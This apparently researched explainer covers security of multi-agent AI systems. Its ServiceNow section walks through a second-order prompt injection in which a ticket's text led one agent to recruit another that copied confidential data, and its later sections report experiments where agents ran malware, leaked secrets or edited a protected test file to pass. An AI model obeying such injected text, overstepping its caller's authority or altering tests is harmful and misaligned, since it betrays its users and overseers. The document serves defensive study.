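# How prompts passed between AI agents get around API security controls, and how shared context changes what a message means

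## How agents pass prompts to one another, and what API security checks

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as searching a database, sending an email or paying an invoice. Companies now run agents in groups, where one agent, the orchestrator, divides a person's request and assigns the parts to the others. The agents pass one another instructions, results and stored conversation in ordinary language, much like the prompts people type into a chatbot.

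Much of this text travels over APIs (application programming interfaces), through which one program accepts requests from another. Organisations have long secured APIs with controls that check who is calling, what that caller may do, and whether the request has the right form, but these controls don't check what the text will lead a language model to do. That depends on the agent's context, which is everything the model reads before it acts: its standing instructions, earlier messages, retrieved documents, memory and the new message.

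### Three checks on an ordinary request

Suppose a company uses an accounting program to pay a supplier. The program sends the payments service a request with four fields: source account, destination account, amount and currency. Before any payments code runs, the request goes through an API gateway, a server that applies the same controls to all traffic coming into the company's services.

Authentication means checking who is making the request. The accounting program has attached an access token, a string that the company's login server issued and signed. The gateway checks the token's signature, its expiry date, and whether it is meant for this service. Passing these checks shows that the request came from something holding the accounting program's credential. The program could still be faulty, and anyone could have typed the numbers into it.

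Authorization means checking whether that caller may perform the requested operation. Suppose a company rule lets the accounting program pay out up to £10,000 a day from the operating account. If a payment request passes the check, the company has allowed the program to make this kind of payment from that account. The rule doesn't cover whether the company owes the supplier any money.

Input validation checks that the request has the permitted form, types and values. The gateway compares the request with a schema, which describes what each field may contain. The amount must be a positive number, the currency must come from a list, and the account number must have the right length and check digits. If the request passes, the payments code can process it without misreading it.

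For this kind of request, the three results settle nearly everything, because a programmer decided in advance what the code does with each field. If the amount field contains 4,200, the code moves 4,200. Ordinary services do keep state, and a request to confirm order 512 means nothing without the stored order. But that order is a typed record with an owner, only certain programs can change it, and a reviewer can read the code that joins it to the request.

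### The two main protocols

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard that lets agents from different makers find each other, exchange messages and delegate tasks. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that connects an agent to tools and data sources. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) describes MCP as the vertical layer, which connects an agent to internal tools and databases, and A2A as the horizontal layer, which connects peers. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024, and Google announced A2A in April 2025. Both now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, under the Linux Foundation; Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported A2A's move there in August. In November 2026, the stable version of A2A was 1.0.1 and 1.1 was a release candidate, according to Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026). MCP names its versions by date, and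 in September 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation gave 2026-07-28 as the latest.

*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) divides an MCP installation into three components. The host is the AI application. The client runs inside the host, queries servers about their capabilities and sends them requests. Each server runs tools or supplies data. In *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, Ghumare (2026) explains that MCP and A2A usually work together, with an agent receiving a job over A2A and then calling MCP servers to complete it.

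### One message between two agents

To ask a payments agent to pay the supplier, a purchasing agent first fetches the payments agent's Agent Card, the document in which an A2A agent states its identity, skills, address and accepted login methods. By default, the card is at a fixed path on the agent's web domain. The purchasing agent then logs in using one of the methods on the card. Rijo lists the options as an API key, HTTP authentication, OAuth 2.0, OpenID Connect and mutual TLS. Once logged in, the purchasing agent calls an operation named SendMessage.

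A message has an identifier, a role and a list of parts, each of which holds text, a file or structured data. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* documentation also lists two optional fields: a task ID, which ties the message to a unit of work already under way, and a context ID, which ties it to a conversation. The role is either user or agent. In the sample client that Ghumare prints, the calling program labels its own message "user", the label chat systems commonly give to a human's turn.

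In its three checks, the payments agent's gateway confirms that the token is genuine, that the purchasing agent is allowed to send messages to the payments agent, and that the object matches the A2A schema. A text part matches the schema if the field contains a string.

Next, the receiving software combines the message with what it has stored. According to A2A Protocol's *Life of a Task* documentation, an agent built on a language model can use the context ID to manage the model's context, and implementations differ. LangChain's agent server maps the context ID to a stored conversation thread and starts a new context if the caller omits the ID. MuleSoft's broker, which routes work among agents, starts each new task with the earlier conversation whenever a caller reuses an ID. Pydantic's *fasta2a* library stores tasks in the protocol's format and keeps the conversation separately in whatever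 format suits the agent, so someone who audits the task records has not necessarily seen what the model read.

The payments agent's software then combines the standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the earlier conversation, anything it has retrieved from memory or documents, and the new message into one long text. In the minimal server that Ghumare shows, a single line of code passes the incoming message's text directly to the agent. The model generates a continuation. If the continuation is a tool call, it consists of a tool's name and arguments, such as an account number and an amount. The software sends the call to an MCP server, which checks the arguments against the tool's input schema and makes the payment. The result goes back into the context, and the model continues until the task is complete.

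The purchasing agent sees almost none of this because A2A treats the other agent as opaque. The caller gets a card, a task ID, the task's states and the final output, while the other agent's tools, memory and plan stay hidden. So conventional validation happens when the message comes in and when the tool call goes out. Between those points a model interprets text, and reviewers have no rule they can inspect for how it will do so.

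### Three ways around the checks

Some text reaches an agent without passing through a gateway. Engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, describe their in-house assistant in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*. About twenty of its specialist agents run inside one service, where the orchestrator reaches them by plain function calls. Only three specialists had to move out of that service and behind A2A. The design is sensible, but a control at the network's edge doesn't inspect anything passed among the twenty. Text in shared memory can also reach an agent without passing through a gateway, sometimes days after it was written. One agent might store a note on Monday that another retrieves on Friday while handling an unrelated request. The database may authenticate the agent that writes the note, but this only establishes that the agent is allowed to store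 notes.

Wibowo and Polyzos (2026), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, use the term "memory poisoning" for planting harmful records in an agent's memory store. In one variant, the attacker manipulates retrieval so that the agent fetches a compromised record and combines it with a harmless request into a dangerous plan. Inspecting the request alone would not reveal the attack. They recommend treating every memory store as a trust boundary, with access controls on the store and validation of whatever the agent retrieves.

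Other text does go through the gateway, which accepts it because it is valid. Prompt injection usually works this way: a model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction. Databases once had a similar weakness, because programs pasted a user's input into a database command, and a crafted input could become part of the command. Programmers largely fixed this by sending the command and the data separately. Language models have no equivalent separation. They receive instructions and data in one sequence, which also contains the labels that mark which is which. Training makes a model respect those labels most of the time but doesn't guarantee it. Checking the text against a schema doesn't help, because an injected instruction is a valid string.

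A valid Agent Card can carry injected instructions. Ghumare (2026), in the second part of *A2A v1.0*, relays a case from the security company Palo Alto Networks in which a card's descriptions and example prompts carry such instructions into the client agent's model. At Eon, the orchestrator's software generates a tool description from each card, so text that a stranger wrote about their own agent influences when the orchestrator calls it. A2A lets publishers sign their cards, and a valid signature proves that the holder of the key signed the text and that nobody has altered it since. A publisher can still sign a card that contains a harmful sentence. To prevent the harm, the client would have to keep the card's prose away from the model or limit what the model can do after reading it.

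An agent can also cause harm by acting with its own credentials when those are wider than the caller's. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it is led to use its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. Norm Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* gives the classic case. A compiler on a shared computer had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held a file of billing records. A user who had no permission to write to that file named it as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

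A modern version of this problem could arise in Eon's system. Its triage agent holds production credentials that the engineers say the assistant "has no business holding". When the assistant sends that agent a question, it passes authentication because it is a known caller, and authorization because it is allowed to ask questions. When the triage agent then reads production data, it passes authorization because it is allowed to read that data. None of these checks verifies that the person who typed the question was entitled to the answer. Eon's engineers recognized the problem in another of their remote agents, which would answer under a service identity (the program's own account) unless the asker's identity was sent with the question. They fixed it there by having the agent read the data catalogue with the calling user's own token. A2A 1.0 has no dedicated field for the person asking, so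 they put the user's identity in the context ID. They say this works because they own both ends of the connection. Context IDs also have ownership problems of their own.

Prompt injection and the confused deputy often appear together, since injected text is a convenient way to mislead a deputy, but either can occur alone. An orchestrator that forwards a junior employee's request unchanged to a more powerful agent creates a confused deputy without any injected text. An injection into an agent that can do only what the attacker could already do involves no confused deputy, and usually does little harm.

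### Why a pass on the message puts no limit on the action

Let m be the message and c the receiving agent's context without it. A validator computes V(m), which is either pass or fail. The agent's action is F(m, c). (Language models usually have some randomness in their output, so F strictly gives a probability for each possible action, but this changes nothing below.)

V(m) = pass limits the action only if F(m, c) stays within some acceptable set for every context c that the agent might hold. V cannot ensure this because it does not take c as an input. Suppose a message m leads to the right action in context c₁ and a harmful one in context c₂. However V is written, it must either pass m, which allows the harm in c₂, or reject m, which blocks legitimate work in c₁.

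The argument doesn't apply to a validator that also reads the context, V(m, c), but such a validator has two practical problems. First, the gateway usually doesn't have c, which is stored by the agent, and a caller in another organisation cannot see it at all. Second, predicting F(m, c) requires a system that can read English about as well as the agent can. That system would be a second language model, which makes its own errors and can only give an estimate, whereas a schema check gives a definite answer.

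Communication theory has a formal counterpart to this. Gholipour, Schaefer and Fettweis (2026), in *Semantic Communication Through the Lens of Context-Dependent Channel Modeling*, write W for the meaning, M for the message and Q for the context, and use Shannon's entropy H, a measure of remaining uncertainty:

H(W | M) ≥ 0 and H(W | M, Q) = 0

A message alone may leave some uncertainty about its meaning, but the context removes it. The same message can express a different meaning when the context changes from q₁ to q₂; the word "date", for example, may refer to a calendar day, an evening out or a fruit. The paper also covers the case in which sender and receiver have different contexts, so the receiver can misread a message that arrived without transmission errors. When the receiver has only part of the sender's context, the formula for the channel's capacity (the highest rate at which meaning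 gets through reliably) loses a term that measures how much the sender's encoding depended on the missing part.

This supports the F(m, c) account, with two reservations. First, the second equation is true by definition, since the paper defines context as whatever information is enough to remove the ambiguity. A real agent's context may not be enough, and the model will often act anyway. Second, the mismatch in the paper comes from unintentional differences in background knowledge, whereas an attacker who can write into the receiver's context can choose the mismatch.

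### The same message in two contexts

Suppose the purchasing agent and the payments agent have discussed an invoice from a printing firm, and the purchasing agent then writes "go ahead with the transfer we agreed".

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Message m | "go ahead with the transfer we agreed" | identical |
| Authentication, authorization, input validation | pass | pass |
| Context c | the two agents settled on paying the printer £4,200, to an account ending 318 | the same, plus one sentence recording that the printer has moved to an account ending 902 |
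| Tool call F(m, c) | transfer £4,200 to the account ending 318 | transfer £4,200 to the account ending 902 |

The added sentence might come from an email that the payments agent summarised, a note in shared memory, or a third agent's reply earlier in the thread. It contains no command and nothing that looks like an attack. It might even be true, because firms do change banks, and in that case paying the old account would be the mistake. The good and bad cases differ in who wrote the sentence and whether that person had the authority to change the printer's bank details. The wording doesn't show where the sentence came from, so some defences attach provenance labels, which record the source of each piece of text, to everything in the context.

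The effect can occur without an attacker. At Eon, the definition of "active customer" can legitimately differ by team and region, so one question has several correct answers depending on who asks.

### An older rule about messages

Designers of cryptographic protocols met a version of this problem decades ago. *Prudent Engineering Practice for Cryptographic Protocols*, which Martín Abadi and Roger Needham first presented in 1994, sets out rules drawn from protocols that had failed. Its first principle is that every message should say what it means: "the interpretation of the message should depend only on its content".

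One of their examples is a flawed protocol by Denning and Sacco, in which Alice sends Bob a secret key for their conversation, with a timestamp and her signature. Both understand that the key is for the two of them, but the signed text doesn't name them. Bob can therefore re-encrypt the signed text for Charlie and send it on. Charlie sees a recent key with Alice's valid signature and concludes that he shares a secret with Alice, when he is actually talking to Bob. Putting both names inside the signed part fixes this, because the text then means the same thing to whoever receives it.

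"Go ahead with the transfer we agreed" breaks the principle because "we", "the transfer" and "agreed" all refer to things outside the message. A message that followed the principle would give the payee, the account, the amount and the invoice number. Agents could write this way, and it would help, but the principle is meant for a receiver that acts only on the message's content. A language model reads even a fully explicit message together with everything else in its context, so a sentence elsewhere in that context about a new bank account can still redirect the payment.

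MCP has moved some way towards the old principle on the tool side. Version 2026-07-28 removes sessions from the protocol (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server that needs to keep data between calls now issues a handle, a reference to the stored item, and the client passes it back as an ordinary argument. The handle still points to stored state, but a check can now find the reference in the request. An A2A context ID is also an explicit reference, but it points to a free-text conversation.

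### What a check on the tool call can do

The argument about V(m) applies to checks on the incoming message, but the agent's action usually passes a second check. To act, the payments agent has to turn the vague sentence into a tool call with an explicit account number and amount. That call is an ordinary API request, so ordinary controls work on it. In the example, a rule that compares the destination account with the company's verified supplier records would refuse the account ending 902, whatever the context contained and however the model interpreted it. A spending limit would likewise cap the loss. These checks limit the action directly, so nobody has to predict what the model will do.

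These checks have their own limits. The check establishes that the payments agent may pay this account this amount, but not that anyone with authority wanted the payment, so a duplicate payment to a verified supplier, within the daily limit, goes through. The check also evaluates the payments agent's permissions rather than the original requester's, unless the system carries the requester's identity all the way to the tool. This is the confused deputy problem again. Reading is harder to police than paying because each database query may be allowed, and the disclosure happens afterwards, when the agent puts the results into a free-text reply.

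Some tools take free text as their main argument, such as the body of an email or a request to another agent. Eon's orchestrator, for example, has a generated tool for each remote agent it can ask, and that tool passes on a question in plain language. A schema check on such a call again establishes only that the argument is a string, and the string's effect depends on the next agent's context.

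## A ServiceNow support ticket that made one agent call a more powerful one

ServiceNow sells a cloud platform on which companies run IT help desks and other internal services. The security company AppOmni (2025) puts its customers at 8,400 organisations. An employee with a broken laptop files a ticket, a database record with fields such as a category and a free-text description, and support staff work through the tickets. ServiceNow also supplies AI agents for this work, which in 2025 carried the name Now Assist. (ServiceNow has since rebranded these products as ServiceNow Otto.)

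In November 2025, AppOmni published research by Aaron Costello, then its chief of security research. Costello had written a support ticket that led one ServiceNow agent to call a more powerful one, which copied confidential text to a place where an unauthorised user could read it.

Costello calls the technique second-order prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types an instruction into the agent's conversation. Here, the attacker saves the instruction in a record, and nothing happens until someone else asks an agent to read it. The agent then works with that person's permissions, which may be much wider than the attacker's. The most exposed agents are those whose job includes reading fields that someone other than the requesting user filled in. This includes most help desk agents, since one person writes a ticket for another to read.

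### How the agents find each other

Now Assist agents could call one another even if nobody had put them in the same workflow. Three settings controlled this, and all three allowed it by default.

For one agent to call another, the language model had to support agent discovery. Both models that customers could choose, ServiceNow's own and one from Azure OpenAI, supported it. The agents also had to belong to the same team. When an administrator deployed several agents to one chat assistant, the platform automatically grouped them into a team, often without the administrator realising. Finally, each agent had to be marked "discoverable", which the platform did when someone published it. An administrator who published two agents to the same assistant therefore let them call each other, probably without meaning to.

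Two background components matched tasks to agents. The ReAct engine managed the flow of information between agents and handed out tasks. Its name is short for "reasoning and acting", a common design in which a model alternates between working out the next step and calling a tool. When the engine needed an agent for a task, the Orchestrator searched the team's discoverable agents for the most suitable one. In AppOmni's description, the origin of the task does not affect the search.

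### The demonstration

Costello set up a chat channel that only an administrator could use and deployed two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents to it. The first was a categorisation agent, which, according to ServiceNow's *Example AI agent*, fetches a ticket's details and then assigns it a category, a subcategory and the affected equipment or software. The second was a record-management agent, which could read, create and update records in any table derived from the platform's general task table, including the ticket table. Costello also created an ordinary user who could file tickets but not read other people's.

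Acting as the ordinary user, Costello filed a ticket whose description contained instructions for any agent that read it. According to the instructions, the agent could finish its assigned task only if it also copied the description of a confidential ticket into Costello's ticket. The instructions also suggested getting help from other agents if necessary.

The attack took effect when the administrator asked the categorisation agent to process the ticket. The agent fetched the description, and its model followed the text as if it were part of the task. The categorisation agent could not do the copying, so the platform brought in the record-management agent, which read the confidential ticket and wrote its contents into the new one. The ordinary user then opened their own ticket and read the confidential text.

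ServiceNow's documentation makes it possible to work out which access rule applied at each point. The platform uses access control lists (ACLs), which state the roles a user needs in order to open a record or call an agent. By default, according to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents*, an agent runs as the user who called it. If that agent leads to another component, the platform checks the next component's list against the identity under which the first one was running. With those rules, the demonstration looks like this:

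| Step | Whose permissions the platform checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary user tries to open the confidential ticket | Ordinary user's | Refused |
| The ordinary user files a new ticket | Ordinary user's | Passes, because this user may file tickets and the description may hold any text |
| The administrator calls the categorisation agent | Administrator's | Passes, because the administrator may use the agent |
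| The categorisation agent reads the new ticket | Administrator's | Passes, because the administrator may read it |
| The platform brings in the record-management agent | Administrator's, carried over from the first agent | Passes, because the administrator may use this agent too |
| The record-management agent reads the confidential ticket | Administrator's | Passes, because the administrator may read it |
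| The record-management agent updates the new ticket | Administrator's | Passes, because the administrator may edit it |
| The ordinary user opens the new ticket | Ordinary user's | Passes, because this user owns it |

Each result is correct under the rule, since the ordinary user couldn't open the confidential ticket and the administrator was entitled to do everything the agents did. But the administrator had asked only for a category. The request to copy came from the ordinary user's text, and once an agent read that text, the platform evaluated the request as the administrator's. This is a confused deputy problem with two agents between the attacker and the data.

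A different kind of rule could have blocked the copy. Before an agent writes text into a record, the platform could check that everyone who can read the destination is also allowed to read the source. Military computer systems have used a similar rule since the 1970s to stop a program that has read secret data from writing to an unclassified file. The access rules in ServiceNow's documentation check each read and each write separately, so they allow a permitted read followed by a permitted write. Comparing readers wouldn't require interpreting the ticket's wording, but it would also block some legitimate work, such as using a restricted engineering ticket to tell a customer when a fault will be fixed.

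### What an injected agent can reach

The categorisation agent had a narrow job, and narrow tools normally limit the harm an injection can do. Agent discovery weakened that limit. Let P be the set of operations that the requesting user may perform, and let T₁, T₂, … Tₙ be the operations that each of the n agents in a team can carry out with its tools. If the first agent works alone, an injection into it can reach at most P ∩ T₁, the operations that are in both sets. If the agent can recruit its whole team, the limit becomes:

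P ∩ (T₁ ∪ T₂ ∪ … ∪ Tₙ)

One agent with powerful tools raises the risk from every agent on its team that reads untrusted text. The user's permissions still limit what the agents can do, but that gives little protection when the user is an administrator.

In Costello's other tests, more complex prompts led an agent to assign roles to a malicious user, including the administrator role. On a system with outgoing email set up, Costello could also send information by email. Emailed data is harder to contain than a copied ticket because ServiceNow's access rules don't apply to someone else's inbox.

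### The prompt-injection filter

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the tests. It is part of Now Assist Guardian, which monitors the prompts sent to language models and the responses they return. ServiceNow's *Configure security controls* calls Guardian "a runtime layer, not an access layer", meaning that it works independently of access lists and user identities.

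AppOmni's attack succeeded with ServiceNow's prompt injection protection switched on, but the protection may not have been set to block attacks. In July 2025, according to ServiceNow's *Configure prompt injection attack protection*, the feature detected and logged attacks, and blocking the response was optional. AppOmni's result therefore doesn't show whether the filter missed the text or logged it without blocking the response. By March 2026, the same guide gave blocking and logging as the default action, at a medium severity threshold. The default covers most of the company's AI skills, but administrators have to configure platform skills and custom skills themselves.

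Blocking by default is an improvement, but the filter still relies on wording to detect attacks, and many legitimate help desk tickets also ask for a record to be changed. A lower threshold catches subtler manipulation but will presumably block more legitimate tickets too.

### ServiceNow's response

Costello contacted ServiceNow's security team, which confirmed that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. The Hacker News reported that the update made the risks of these settings clearer. Costello also told reporters that the behaviour "isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior".

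ServiceNow's position has some merit, since the access rules worked as documented and customers could change every setting involved. But customers hadn't necessarily chosen any of those settings. Agent discovery was on by default, and AppOmni found that most users and even many administrators didn't know about the components behind it. Clearer documentation helps administrators who look for the risk, but it doesn't change systems already running with the defaults.

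### What the recommended settings would have prevented

AppOmni's first recommendation is supervised execution, in which a person must approve a tool's action before it happens. Costello writes that these attacks succeed only when tools run fully autonomously. In the demonstration, the administrator would have asked for a category and received a request to approve an edit to the ticket's description, which is a good reason to check the edit. Supervision works only if the request shows what text the agent is about to write and where it came from. Even then, an administrator who approves dozens of ticket updates a day could easily approve this one without checking it.

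Approval also has to come from the right person. In October 2025, AppOmni reported a separate flaw that let an attacker impersonate a ServiceNow user. The tool was in supervised mode, but the attacker could give the approval in the user's name. Supervision is also less convenient. Costello advises it for any tool that can create, read, update or delete records, or send email, which covers much of what help-desk agents do.

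A system property can cancel supervised mode. According to ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference*, it lets workflows run fully autonomously, even when their tools would otherwise wait for a person's approval. AppOmni says that when the property is on, an agent with even one autonomous tool runs all its tools autonomously. The property is off by default, and AppOmni recommends keeping it that way. Leaving it off preserves existing approval steps, but would not have stopped an attack through tools an administrator had already set to run autonomously.

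Putting the two agents in separate teams would have stopped the demonstration without relying on anyone to pay attention. The Orchestrator could not have found the record-management agent, so the injected text could have used only the categorisation agent's own tools. The text might still have made that agent assign the wrong category. AppOmni acknowledges that separation reduces the damage after an agent has been misled but doesn't prevent the agent from being misled. Separation also doesn't protect a single agent that reads untrusted text and has powerful tools. If the administrator had asked the record-management agent to tidy up the new ticket, the same text could have worked without recruiting another agent.

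The separation also needs maintenance, because the platform groups agents by the assistant they are deployed to. Someone could later undo it by publishing a powerful agent to the same assistant.

AppOmni's last recommendation is to monitor what agents do. It sells a product for this, AgentGuard, which watches ServiceNow agents and flags or blocks suspicious behaviour, and it launched the product on the day it published the research. Monitoring is a reasonable idea, because if a categorisation task ends with another ticket's text in the description, someone who compares the task with the tools used can easily see that it is odd. But AppOmni had a commercial reason to stress the danger, and its launch announcement gives no detection rates. The research is a demonstration and doesn't measure how often the attack works. The mechanism is better supported, because ServiceNow confirmed it, and the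 advice on supervision and teams uses settings that ServiceNow's customers already have.

### Later changes to the platform

ServiceNow was already adding some new controls before AppOmni published. In a post about a 2025 release, Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee, wrote that anyone setting up an agent now had to specify who could discover and use it. This makes the choice visible, but it would not have helped here, because the administrator was allowed to use both agents. ServiceNow warns customers in *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* that access control lists determine who can call an agent but don't affect what it does once it is running.

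Role masking addresses the second part. It gives an agent a list of approved roles, and the agent may then use a role only if it is on the list and the user who called the agent holds it. If R is the set of operations that the approved roles allow, the outer limit P shrinks to P ∩ R. ServiceNow added role masking in a later patch, according to its *Now Assist AI agents release notes*. The same patch introduced a routing mode for agents that need another agent's help, so ServiceNow was still developing the collaboration feature.

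Masking would have stopped some of Costello's tests but not others. A record-management agent needs a role that lets it read and update tickets. Such a role would normally cover both the confidential ticket and the attacker's, so the copy would still have gone through. But an agent restricted to ticket-handling roles has no authority to grant someone the administrator role.

The customer's administrator also has to enable masking through a system property, according to ServiceNow's *Enable Role Masking for Agents*. Masking doesn't apply to agents that run under their own fixed accounts, which companies use when an agent needs wider permissions than the person calling it (ServiceNow, *Role masking in AI agents*). As of November 2026, an agent without a mask still inherits every role of the user who triggered it, according to ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents*.

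ServiceNow has also removed the record-management agent, in response to the impersonation flaw that AppOmni reported in October 2025. Repeating the demonstration would now take a custom agent with similar tools, which customers can still build. AppOmni advises them to require a review before any new agent goes live.

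## Experiments on how the apparent sender changes what a model does

In the ServiceNow demonstration, one agent read an attacker's text and a more powerful agent did the copying. The second agent might not have obeyed if the same request had reached it another way. Several research groups have tested whether language models respond differently to a request or advice when it appears to come from another agent. The answer affects security design, because an obvious remedy for misleading messages is to tell the model who sent them.

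### One harmful command by three routes

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tried to make agents install malware on their host computers. They tested 18 models that were current in July 2025, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and several makers of open-weight models. Each prompt combined a command that would unpack and run a hidden program with a message pressing the model to run the command at once. Three versions of the command and two of the message gave six prompts, and the researchers ran each up to three times per model.

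The text reached the model by one of three routes. In the direct route, a user typed it to an agent that could run commands on the computer. In the document route, an innocent user asked an ordinary question, and the agent retrieved a document in which the attacker had hidden the text in tiny white letters on a white background. In the peer route, an agent that couldn't run commands read the same poisoned document and passed the command to a second agent that could run it.

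| Route | Models compromised at least once | Successful combinations of model and prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 17 of 18 (94.4%) | about 80 of 108 |
| Document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) | about 63 of 108 |
| Peer agent | 18 of 18 (100%) | about 88 of 108 |

Conventional checks would not have blocked the harmful command on any route, because the agent was allowed to run commands and the tool accepted any string as a command. Only a refusal by the model could prevent the harm. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy and drop safety rules that they apply to humans and documents.

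The headline percentages are weak support for this. A model counted as vulnerable after one success in up to 18 attempts, so a model that nearly always refused was counted the same as one that always complied. The gap between 94.4% and 100% comes from one model, Llama 4, which resisted the direct prompt. Llama 4 also resisted the document, as did Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, and these three models account for the gap between 83.3% and 100%.

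The last column of the table, which comes from the paper's detailed results, is more informative and shows success rates of about 74%, 58% and 81%. Roughly a third of the models obeyed more of the six prompts when they came through a peer than when they came directly, but nearly as many obeyed fewer. The large increases were in models that otherwise mostly refused: Claude Opus 4 went from two prompts to five, Claude Sonnet 4 from one to four, and Llama 4 from none to four. Something about the peer route weakened these models' refusals, though it may not have been trust.

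### What else changed along with the sender

Lupinacci and colleagues argue that their tests isolated trust between agents because each agent's internal structure stayed the same, but the agents' standing instructions differed. In the direct route, the instructions said that user requests could contain text, explanations or commands. In the peer route, they told the receiving agent that other agents would invoke it to complete specific operations. Its only job was to carry out the instructions it received and return the output, so running a command was normal for it.

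The receiving agent also saw much less, because the first agent forwarded only the command, without the pressing message, the document or the user's unrelated question. The message was the most suspicious part of the attack. One version used odd spellings to get past filters, and the other told the model to ignore everything it knew. In the direct tests, the two Claude models identified the text as malicious every time they refused. If they recognised the attack partly by the message, forwarding only the command removed some of the evidence they had relied on.

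The researchers noticed that the second agent needed no manipulative framing, and they took this as a sign of trust. The same result would also be expected if the framing had been making the attack easier to recognize.

A little notation shows why the experiment can't settle this. Let p(s, t) be the probability that a model runs the command when it appears to come from sender s with surrounding text t. Then:

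p(peer, bare) − p(user, full) = [p(peer, bare) − p(user, bare)] + [p(user, bare) − p(user, full)]

The first bracket is the effect of changing the sender, and the second is the effect of removing the surrounding text. The experiment measured only the left-hand side. Separating the two effects requires p(user, bare), how often the model runs the bare command when it comes from a user, and none of the six prompts tested that.

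One of the paper's follow-up tests counts against the trust explanation. The researchers took three models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and replaced the general command tool with one meant only for checking whether a network address responds. The attack text attached a further command to the address. This worked by the direct and document routes, where the message pressed the model to pass on the whole string. By the peer route it failed on all three models, because the receiving agent picked out the address and dropped the rest. If models simply trusted their peers more, the peer route should have worked at least as well as the others. (Ordinary input validation would also have stopped this version, since a tool that expects an address can reject anything else.)

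When the researchers switched to a file-search program with a built-in option for running commands, all three models ran the harmful command through the peer route too. They call this pattern "capability implies permission", meaning that a model with a suitable tool tends to use it when asked. This describes the results better than peer trust does, and it applies to all three routes.

### How to separate the sender from the context

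The deciding experiment would use one agent with the same tools and the same standing instructions throughout, and vary two things independently:

| | Command alone | Command with the suspicious text around it |
|---|---|---|
| Label: from a user | missing | direct route |
| Label: from another agent | peer route | missing |

If peer trust explains the result, the model should refuse the bare command from a user and obey the full suspicious text from an agent. If lost context explains it, the model should tend to obey the bare command and refuse the full text, whoever sends it. The experimenters would need to compare refusal rates over many runs and include harmless commands, to distinguish a model that detects suspicious requests from one that refuses everything. A second version could vary the receiving agent's standing instructions to measure how much its narrow job contributed.

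Lost context can't explain the whole attack, though, because the first agent in the peer route read the poisoned document in full and still forwarded the command. Models may treat forwarding a command as less harmful than running it. Measuring separately how often the first agent forwards the command and how often the second runs it would show where the safeguard fails.

### Evidence from related experiments

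The closest study to the missing comparison concerns honest mistakes. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a model a question and enough evidence to answer it, then added another model's message, which was sometimes wrong. After seeing the message, the receiving models wrongly answered 297 (11%) of the 2,667 questions they could answer without it. The researchers audited 82 of these errors and found that the receiver had copied the message's wrong answer in 77.

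They then kept the message the same and changed its label from a teammate's output to an unverified tool's output, or removed the label. The error rate didn't detectably change. On the question set with the most data, the differences for two of the three models were within five percentage points. The receivers seem to have followed the message because of its content, regardless of its apparent sender. This is only indirect evidence against peer trust, because accepting a wrong answer to a quiz question is very different from following a harmful command.

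Other studies show that losing context during delegation can cause harm. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, built 300 computer tasks in which the user's request was harmless but carrying it out could do damage, for example by sending a document full of passwords to an outsider. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caused harm in 73.0% of the tasks when it worked alone. When GPT-5 divided the work and Claude carried out the pieces, the figure was 92.7%. According to the researchers, the rate rose because a single subtask does not show what the whole job will do, and Claude could not recover the user's original intent even from all the subtasks joined together. Some of the rise may instead be due to the step limits, since the two-agent system could take up to 25 steps per task and Claude alone only 15.

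In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026), an orchestrator had to get information from a poisoned data store, either by reading it directly or by asking a sub-agent to summarise it. A weaker sub-agent's summaries kept the warning sign in only 96 of 180 cases, and the orchestrator then adopted the planted claim 75 times. In a control where the sub-agent was the same strong model as the orchestrator, the error rate matched that of the strong model working alone. If receiving information from a peer were enough to make a model more trusting, errors should have risen there too. The link between the missing warnings and the errors is only a correlation, because the experiment did not randomise what the summaries contained.

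The apparent sender does matter in some experiments. In *ClawSafety* (2026), attackers sent an office agent emails that seemed to come from its user's colleagues. Across eight test cases, the agent leaked all 40 marked secrets when its files listed the colleagues by name. When the researchers replaced the names with job titles and left the attack content unchanged, it leaked 19. The agent had only matched a name in an email to a name in its context, which an attacker can arrange by learning who works there. The paper treats this match as identity verification, but it doesn't establish who sent the email. The emails also appeared to come from humans, so the result isn't evidence that the agent gives other agents special trust.

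An agent's response to another agent also depends on their relative rank. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) had one agent make unsafe requests of another, and the second complied more often when the first had the higher status. In *Lost in Delegation* (2026), orchestrators placed less trust in research that a subagent had done for them, even though their instructions described the subagent as a specialist in factual questions. One orchestrator rejected a book's publication date because it remembered a different one. These results suggest that an agent may defer to whoever assigns it work, and they don't fit a general trust in peers. The receiving agent in the malware experiment was also being assigned work by another agent.

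On balance, the missing context and the agent's narrow role explain the malware results better than peer trust does, though deference to the caller may also contribute. This is a judgement from related evidence, because no one has yet run the four-way comparison.

### Tests on models from 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the three-route experiment on 2026 models. The closest test is *The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026), which gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash software repairs that they could complete only by editing a protected test file. In some runs, the model read that another agent had edited the file and had either faced no consequences or had the change blocked as a violation. In others, it read a forged message saying that a "principal", the human in charge, had authorised the edit.

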